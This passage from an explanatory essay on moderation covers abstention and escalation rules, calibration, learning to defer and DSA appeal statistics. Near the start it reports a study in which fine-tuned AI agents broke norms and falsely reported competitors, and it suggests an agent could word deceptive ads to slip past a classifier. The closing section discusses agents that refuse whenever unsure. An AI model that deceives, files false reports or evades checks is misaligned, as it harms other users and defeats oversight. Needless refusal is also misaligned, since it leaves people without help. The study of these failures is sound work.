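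Half the agents in each group were bad actors. Ye and Steinhardt made some of them by fine-tuning a model on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations, and others by instructing a model to win at all costs. In the simplest system, any report led to removal. The fine-tuned bad actors broke the norms more often than the others, and in the marketing and chatbot simulations they also filed many false reports against competitors, which nobody had trained them to do. The system removed good agents almost as fast as bad ones.

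The same fine-tuned agents mostly told the truth about fishing. Ye and Steinhardt attribute this to self-interest. Overfishing leaves fewer fish for everyone, so an agent benefits when the real culprits are removed, while in marketing it benefits when any competitor is removed. On the repair forum, a plumber who advertises there might report a rival's posts whether or not they break a rule.

Ye and Steinhardt then added a norm classifier, a small language model that checked each report before the system removed anyone. This helped, but agents still faced no penalty for false reports. In a stricter version called Backfire, the system removed any agent whose report the classifier rejected. This also punished honest agents for their own mistakes and for the classifier's.

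Their other solution was to give each agent a reputation. If the classifier has upheld $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, the agent's reputation is

$$\rho = \frac{2+v}{3+v+f},$$

which starts at 2/3. A report adds the reporter's reputation to a suspicion score for the accused, and the classifier looks at the case once that score reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone, while an agent with a poor record needs support from others. The weakness is that an agent can repair its reputation by mixing true reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt countered this by replacing $f$ with $k(1 + 2 + \dots + f)$, so that each false report costs more than the one before. With $k = 3$, the reputations work out as follows:

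| Record | Simple reputation | Escalating penalty |
|---|---|---|
| No reports yet | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 true, 3 false | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| 10 true, 10 false | 0.52 | 0.07 |

Each system ran in 12 settings, one for each combination of the three simulations and four kinds of bad actor. The score measures how well a system removes violators while sparing agents that comply. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random.

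| System | Worst of 12 | Best of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove whoever is reported | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Check each report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
| Check, and remove authors of rejected reports (Backfire) | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Simple reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Reputation with escalating penalty | 1.77 | 4.47 |

No system did best in every setting. The escalating penalty never gave the highest peak, but it was first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the sensible choice for an operator who doesn't know what kind of bad actor to expect. Part of its advantage is that it never removes an agent for a false report, so an honest agent that makes one mistake loses influence but stays in the group.

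These results depend on another language model's labels for which agents had broken a norm. A more expensive model's labels matched for about 81–89% of the agents, and the cheaper model tended to miss violations. Agreement between two models doesn't establish that people would judge the agents the same way. The bad actors also attacked only the reporting system. Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that a more sophisticated agent could target the classifier itself, for instance by wording a deceptive advertisement so that the small model doesn't flag it. A true report about that advertisement would then count as false and damage the reputation of the agent that filed it.

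## Passing unclear cases to people: abstention, escalation and appeal

Suppose the repair forum's classifier gives the ceiling post a 0.6 probability of being low-effort. If it has to output the more likely verdict, it will remove a post that many members would have kept. If it can abstain, it can send the post to a moderator, who can study the photograph and ask how old the house is. Moderators can't review every post, so the forum needs a rule for which ones to send them.

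### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out such a rule in 1970. It counts a mistake as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of $c$. If a classifier's best answer has probability $q$ of being right, giving that answer loses $1-q$ on average, so the classifier should answer only when $1-q$ is less than $c$. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) uses the example of $c = 0.2$. The classifier then calls a post a violation if the probability that it is one is above 0.8, calls it acceptable if that probability is below 0.2, and sends the rest to review.

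On the repair forum, the two kinds of mistake do unequal harm. Say that a wrongful removal costs 10, because the author may never come back, that a missed violation costs 4 and that a review costs 1. If $p$ is the probability of a violation and reviewers are always right, the expected costs are:

| Action | Expected cost | Ceiling post ($p = 0.6$) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | $10(1-p)$ | 4.0 |
| Keep | $4p$ | 2.4 |
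| Review | $1$ | 1.0 |

Removal costs less than review when $10(1-p) < 1$, which means $p > 0.9$. Keeping the post costs less than review when $4p < 1$, which means $p < 0.25$. So the classifier should remove posts above 0.9, keep those below 0.25 and send the rest to a moderator. With $w$ for the cost of a wrongful removal, $m$ for a missed violation and $r$ for a review, the general rule is

$$\text{keep if } p < \frac{r}{m}, \qquad \text{remove if } p > 1 - \frac{r}{w}, \qquad \text{otherwise review.}$$

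The thresholds meet when $r$ reaches $wm/(w+m)$, about 2.9 in this example. If $r$ is higher than that, no post is worth reviewing, and the classifier should remove everything above 0.71 and keep the rest.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) uses a version of the rule in which the cost of a review can vary from case to case. A forty-minute video of a noisy boiler, for example, takes longer to check than a photograph. If reviewing the video costs 2, the thresholds move to 0.5 and 0.8.

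Somebody has to choose these costs, and the choice is partly moral. A forum that leaves posts up when in doubt is in effect setting $w$ high. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that people seldom know the costs, and proposes limiting the share of cases the classifier may pass to people. Moderators who can't agree on how bad a wrongful removal is may still agree that they can review fifty posts a day.

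### Why the probabilities must be calibrated

The thresholds work well only if the probabilities are accurate. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 90% of the posts it scores at 0.9 turn out to be violations. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports that Fumera and colleagues showed that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain large errors.

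Such errors often come from training on a set in which half the posts are violations. A score of 0.9 on that set means odds of 9 to 1. On a live forum where 5% of posts are violations, the same evidence gives odds of $9 \times 5/95$, or about 0.47 to 1, which is a probability of 0.32. If the forum removed posts at that score, about two in three removals would be mistakes.

Moderators can check for this by grouping recent posts by score and counting the violations in each group. If 70 of 100 posts with scores near 0.95 were violations, the forum should treat a score near 0.95 as about a 70% chance of a violation and send such posts to review. With 100 posts, the margin of error is about nine percentage points either way. Moderators need to repeat the count whenever the rules, the members or the model change. Mazzoni and Failla found that Jev's confident answers were right less often than its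 scores implied.

### Unsure about the post, or unsure about the norm

Even a calibrated score of 0.5 can have two different causes. Suppose the forum trains four classifiers on different samples of its labels, and each predicts the share of members who would call a post low-effort. All four predict 0.5 for a joke picture of a badly hung door, because half the members consider such pictures low-effort. Two predict 0.95 and two predict 0.05 for the forum's first video of a rattling pipe. Both averages are 0.5, but the classifiers disagree about the video because their training data included too few videos.

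With $H$ for entropy in bits and $\bar p$ for the average of $K$ predictions, the total uncertainty separates into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) \;=\; \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} H(p_k) \;+\; I.$$

The first part is the uncertainty in each classifier's own prediction, called aleatoric uncertainty. The second, $I$, is called epistemic uncertainty and comes from disagreement between the classifiers. The sum is 1 + 0 for the joke picture and 0.29 + 0.71 for the video. More labelled videos would make the four classifiers agree more, while more labelled joke pictures would only confirm that members are divided.

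The two cases therefore need different reviewers. Any experienced moderator can label the video, and the label will improve the next classifier. The joke picture needs someone with the authority to decide what the forum allows, because a single moderator's label would hide the fact that this is still unsettled.

This test can miss cases because all four classifiers learned from the same forum. Moderators there removed short posts about the smell of paint and drains, so all four classifiers might confidently remove the first post about a smell of gas. Classifiers can also be confident where members are split. If 60% of members object to a type of joke, a classifier trained on majority votes will give it a score close to 1, so Chow's rule never sends such jokes to a moderator. A forum that wants people to see these cases has to predict disagreement directly. *Venire* does this with a model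 trained on moderation logs, and sends the cases most likely to divide moderators to a panel.

### Learning to defer

Chow's rule in its simple form assumes that reviewers make no mistakes. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel proposed "learning to defer", in which a system also learns how reliable its reviewers are by comparing their past answers with the correct ones. If a reviewer gets a share $e$ of posts like this one wrong, the expected cost of a review becomes

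$$r + e\,\big[\,w(1-p) + m\,p\,\big].$$

With the forum's costs and moderators who are wrong 15% of the time, the range of scores that go to review shrinks from 0.25–0.90 to about 0.51–0.82. The ceiling post still goes to a moderator, because review costs 1.96 and keeping the post costs 2.4. If moderators were wrong about such posts 30% of the time, review would cost 2.92 and the classifier should leave the post up.

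Some of the best results come from medicine. Dvijotham and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*, built a system that learns when to rely on a diagnostic model and when to defer to a clinician. On past breast-screening records from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false alarms than the usual arrangement of two readers and an arbitrator, missed cancers at the same rate, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. Clinicians did not work with the system on live cases.

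This would be harder to do on a forum. Researchers can count a reader's mistakes in breast screening because later tests can establish whether a patient had cancer. The "correct" answer on a forum is usually another moderator's opinion, so a reviewer's apparent error rate may measure disagreement about the norm.

Posts sent for human review may also have to wait in a queue. Earlier work on learning to defer assigned each review a fixed penalty and assumed that the answer comes back at once. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (2024) adds a review system that can become congested. Its algorithm, shown to be near-optimal in the paper's mathematical model, accounts for both the delay and the harm from posts nobody reviews. It also allows for the classifier learning from a selective sample, because only reviewed posts get new labels. If a forum's classifier confidently removes every post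 about gas, no moderator will see one and correct the classifier. A simple precaution is to send reviewers a small random sample of the confident decisions too.

### What happens when a person takes the case

On a small forum, a second moderator can judge an escalated post without seeing the first verdict, and a panel can decide if the two disagree. *Venire* reports that panels made decisions more consistent and exposed disagreements that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Some cases need particular knowledge, so the repair forum could send posts about gas, mains electricity or load-bearing walls to members who work in those trades, putting gas posts first.

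Meta pays for a much more elaborate panel, the Oversight Board, which began work in 2020. Its members are academics, media veterans and civil society figures who review selected appeals from Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Five members normally consider each case, including at least one from the region concerned, and the Board publishes its reasons along with any minority view. According to the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*, Meta must carry out three types of decision. Standard decisions follow an in-depth review, expedited decisions deal with urgent real-world consequences, and summary decisions analyse cases where Meta reversed its own decision after the Board had selected the case.

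The Oversight Board also recommends rule changes, which Meta may refuse. In a 2026 case about posted videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, it recommended that Meta widen its exceptions for posts that raise awareness and give reviewers clearer guidance. If Meta does so, later reviewers will have a written answer to a question the first reviewers had to settle by judgment. The repair forum could do the same by adding the ceiling photograph, the verdict and a one-sentence explanation to its low-effort rule.

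In its annual report for 2024, the Oversight Board said that Meta had implemented or made progress on 74% of its more than 300 recommendations. The 74% includes recommendations that Meta had not finished implementing. Meta's appendix for the second half of 2025 lists 43 policy recommendations, of which 6 were complete, 34 in progress and 3 long-term. The Board also depends on Meta, the company it reviews, for funding. Meta considered abandoning the Board before committing $13 million to keep it running through at least 2028, according to Social Media Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*.

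Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act also lets users take a dispute with a platform to a certified independent body. One such body, the Dublin-based Appeals Centre Europe, describes its process in its *Transparency Report* (2026). The user fills in a form, free of charge. Staff check that the dispute is in scope, then ask the platform for the content. Reviewers decide whether the platform followed its own policies, including any exceptions, and take human rights into account. If the platform doesn't send the content within 30 days, the centre may make a "default decision" in the user's favour without seeing it.

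In one case, Facebook removed a Czech photographer's artistic nude even though he had blurred the nipples as its rules required. The reviewers recommended restoring the picture for adults only, and Meta did so in March 2026, about three months after the complaint. A classifier limited to "violation" and "no violation" couldn't have produced that outcome.

### Volumes and overturn rates

Few disputes go beyond a platform's own appeals process. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users had appealed 165 million decisions through platforms' internal systems since the law took effect, and platforms had reversed 30% of them. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a blog analysis of the largest platforms' own reports, counts 45.3 million internal complaints with a known outcome in the second half of 2025 and only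 14,989 disputes submitted to outside bodies. According to *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026), one such body, Appeals Centre Europe, received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026, compared with about 24,000 in the year to March.

| Reviewer | Period | Cases | Platform's decision overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms themselves | since the law took effect | 165 million appealed | 30% |
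| Platforms themselves | July–December 2025 | 45.3 million decided | 39% |
| Outside bodies (Facebook, Instagram, TikTok) | January–June 2025 | over 1,800 reviewed | 52% of closed cases |
| Outside bodies (largest platforms) | July–December 2025 | 7,770 decided | 85.5% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content seen | April 2025–March 2026 | 2,907 decided | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, content seen | October 2025–September 2026 | not stated | 74% |

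The rates aren't comparable, partly because of default decisions, which are made without reviewers seeing the content. In the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe made 7,378 default decisions and 2,907 in which reviewers saw the content. Counting defaults as losses for the platform raises the overturn rate from 59% to 88%. Defaults probably also explain much of the 85.5% rate for outside bodies. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a Berlin body, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of its concluded proceedings, but in 72.1% of those where it carried out a substantive legal review. Some of the people who wrote the article work for User Rights.

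Nor does an overturn rate measure how often a platform is wrong, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Take two imaginary platforms and assume that reviewers are always right:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removals | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrongful removals | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrongful removals appealed | 600 | 500 |
| Correct removals appealed | 490 | 900 |
| Overturn rate | 55% | 36% |

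Platform B makes five times as many mistakes but has the lower overturn rate, perhaps because its appeal form is hard to find. Real overturn rates need the same caution. The shopping site SHEIN reversed 93.5% of the complaints it decided and YouTube 9.6%, according to *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, but this doesn't mean that SHEIN gets nine in ten of all its decisions wrong. The Oversight Board's cases are an even narrower selection. In 2023 it received nearly 400,000 appeals, issued just over 50 decisions and overturned Meta in about 90% of them. In the cases the board settled by summary decision, Meta had already admitted the mistake.

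A change in the mix of cases can also change the overturn rate, even if moderation stays the same. Appeals Centre Europe's overturn rate rose from 59% to 74% between two reports, as complaints about scams became its largest category. EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026) puts the rate at 86% for scams that platforms had left up. If the rate for all other cases had stayed at 59%, scams would need to be about 56% of the reviewed cases to account for the whole rise. The mix probably explains part of the rise, but the published totals don't show how much.

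To learn its real error rate, a platform has to draw a random sample of all its decisions, including those nobody appealed, and have people judge them without seeing the original verdicts. A forum can do this in an evening with a sample of a hundred posts.

### Capacity, delay and reviewers' own mistakes

Critics of escalation say there will never be enough reviewers. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, tested Instagram by reporting 253 accounts and posts. In 20 cases Instagram replied that it lacked the capacity to review them, according to Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue*. Chow's rule partly addresses this shortage, because moderators can raise the penalty it assigns to a review as the queue grows. Doubling the penalty from 1 to 2 narrows the range of scores that go to review from 0.25–0.90 to 0.50–0.80. The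 forum then accepts more automatic mistakes but keeps its moderators for the posts where they help most.

Delay is harder to defend, because a decision after two months is little use to someone who needed an answer about a boiler. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to decide a case in the year to March 2026, though it has since cut about two weeks from its turnaround time. While a case waits, the forum should give the post whichever status has the lower expected loss. For the ceiling post, the expected loss is 2.4 if it stays up and 4 if it is taken down, so it should stay visible. Posts that could lead to serious harm need a faster queue.

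A reviewer may also approve the machine's suggestion without checking it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. Even among the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Moderation is a different task, but a tired volunteer who sees "94% low-effort" beside a post has a similar reason not to think about it. The forum can hide the score until the reviewer has answered, and include a few posts with settled verdicts to identify reviewers who approve everything.

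The strongest objection to escalation is that it moves inconsistency from the classifier to the people behind it. Moderators of a large subreddit gave conflicting labels to nearly a quarter of comments, and escalated posts are harder than average. In Europe, users can choose among eleven certified bodies, which may read the same policy differently. But a moderator can explain a decision, hear the author's side and change the rule, and a classifier's score alone can't do these things. Panels and binding precedents reduce the inconsistency but don't remove it. If reviewers keep splitting on the same kind of post, the norm is unsettled, and the forum should put the question to its members instead of adding more reviews.

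An appeal also depends on the platform carrying out the result, and the European bodies' decisions aren't binding. Eder and colleagues report that, by User Rights' measure, content ended up as User Rights had recommended in nearly 90% of cases at TikTok but only about 13% at Meta. Platforms can also obstruct a review much earlier by withholding the content. Appeals Centre Europe asked Google for more than 850 items in the year to September 2026 and received two. In *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, the Commission describes a study it procured, which lists both problems among five areas that need work.

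Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026), in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System*, argue that the fees encourage quantity over quality, because users pay nothing and platforms pay regardless of who wins. They cite a laboratory game in which outside review made a provider's decisions more accurate. But the ruling in that game was binding, and complainants paid a fee that they got back only if they won, so the result offers little support for a free, non-binding system. Sullivan and colleagues observed the system through an industry partnership's working group of platforms. A few months earlier, Hughes (2026), in *The DSA’s Sleeping Giant is Waking Up*, had argued that non-binding decisions still matter because together they reveal recurring mistakes. He runs Appeals Centre Europe, whose costs the platforms cover. His claim is plausible, but appealed cases show only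 the mistakes people complain about, and may miss some common ones.

Users can at least expect better appeal forms. The Commission had found that Facebook and Instagram did not let people explain an appeal or supply evidence. Punto Informatico's *DSA* reported in November 2026 that Meta had promised to add a text box and room for up to three files within four months. For the ceiling post, one sentence from the author about the age of the house might settle the matter without a panel.

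### When an AI model has nobody to ask

An AI agent may meet an unclear case when no reviewer is available, for example while moderating the repair forum overnight. It can ask the author of the ceiling post how old the house is, which helps if a fact is missing but not if members disagree about the norm. It can decline to act and leave a note for the morning. It can also take a step that a moderator could easily undo, such as hiding the post.

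The cost rule also covers the last option, hiding a post until a moderator reviews it. If wrongly hiding a post overnight costs 3, and every hidden post costs another 0.5 for the later review, hiding costs $0.5 + 3(1-p)$. This is less than the cost of keeping the post up when $p$ is above 0.5, and less than the cost of removing it when $p$ is below about 0.93. At $p = 0.6$, the agent should hide the ceiling post, though it should leave the post up if the only alternative is deletion.

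Developers' published guidance is similar. Versions of OpenAI's Model Spec from 2025 ask models to weigh the consequences of a wrong assumption against the burden of a clarifying question, and to confer with the user before major or irreversible steps in a long task. When two of its highest-ranking principles conflict, the default is inaction. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model to read unclear passages in the way that makes the whole document most coherent, taking account of the stated reasons behind it. Its absolute prohibitions apply only to flagrant cases, and the model should use broader judgment in doubtful ones, much as Hart recommended for the penumbra. If the model has concerns about a task, it should preferably raise them or decline rather than take drastic action on its own. The constitution also suggests that an agent on a long task find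 a way to ask a person a question, or make its choices clear and reversible, so that it can keep working in the meantime.

This guidance leaves the model to judge when a case is unclear enough to stop. An agent that asks about every post doesn't help the moderators, and one that declines whenever it has doubts will repeat the unhelpful refusals that Pattison and colleagues found. An undo button in the software also doesn't make a step reversible. If the agent hides the post about a smell of gas until morning, a moderator can restore it, but the author will have spent the night without an answer.
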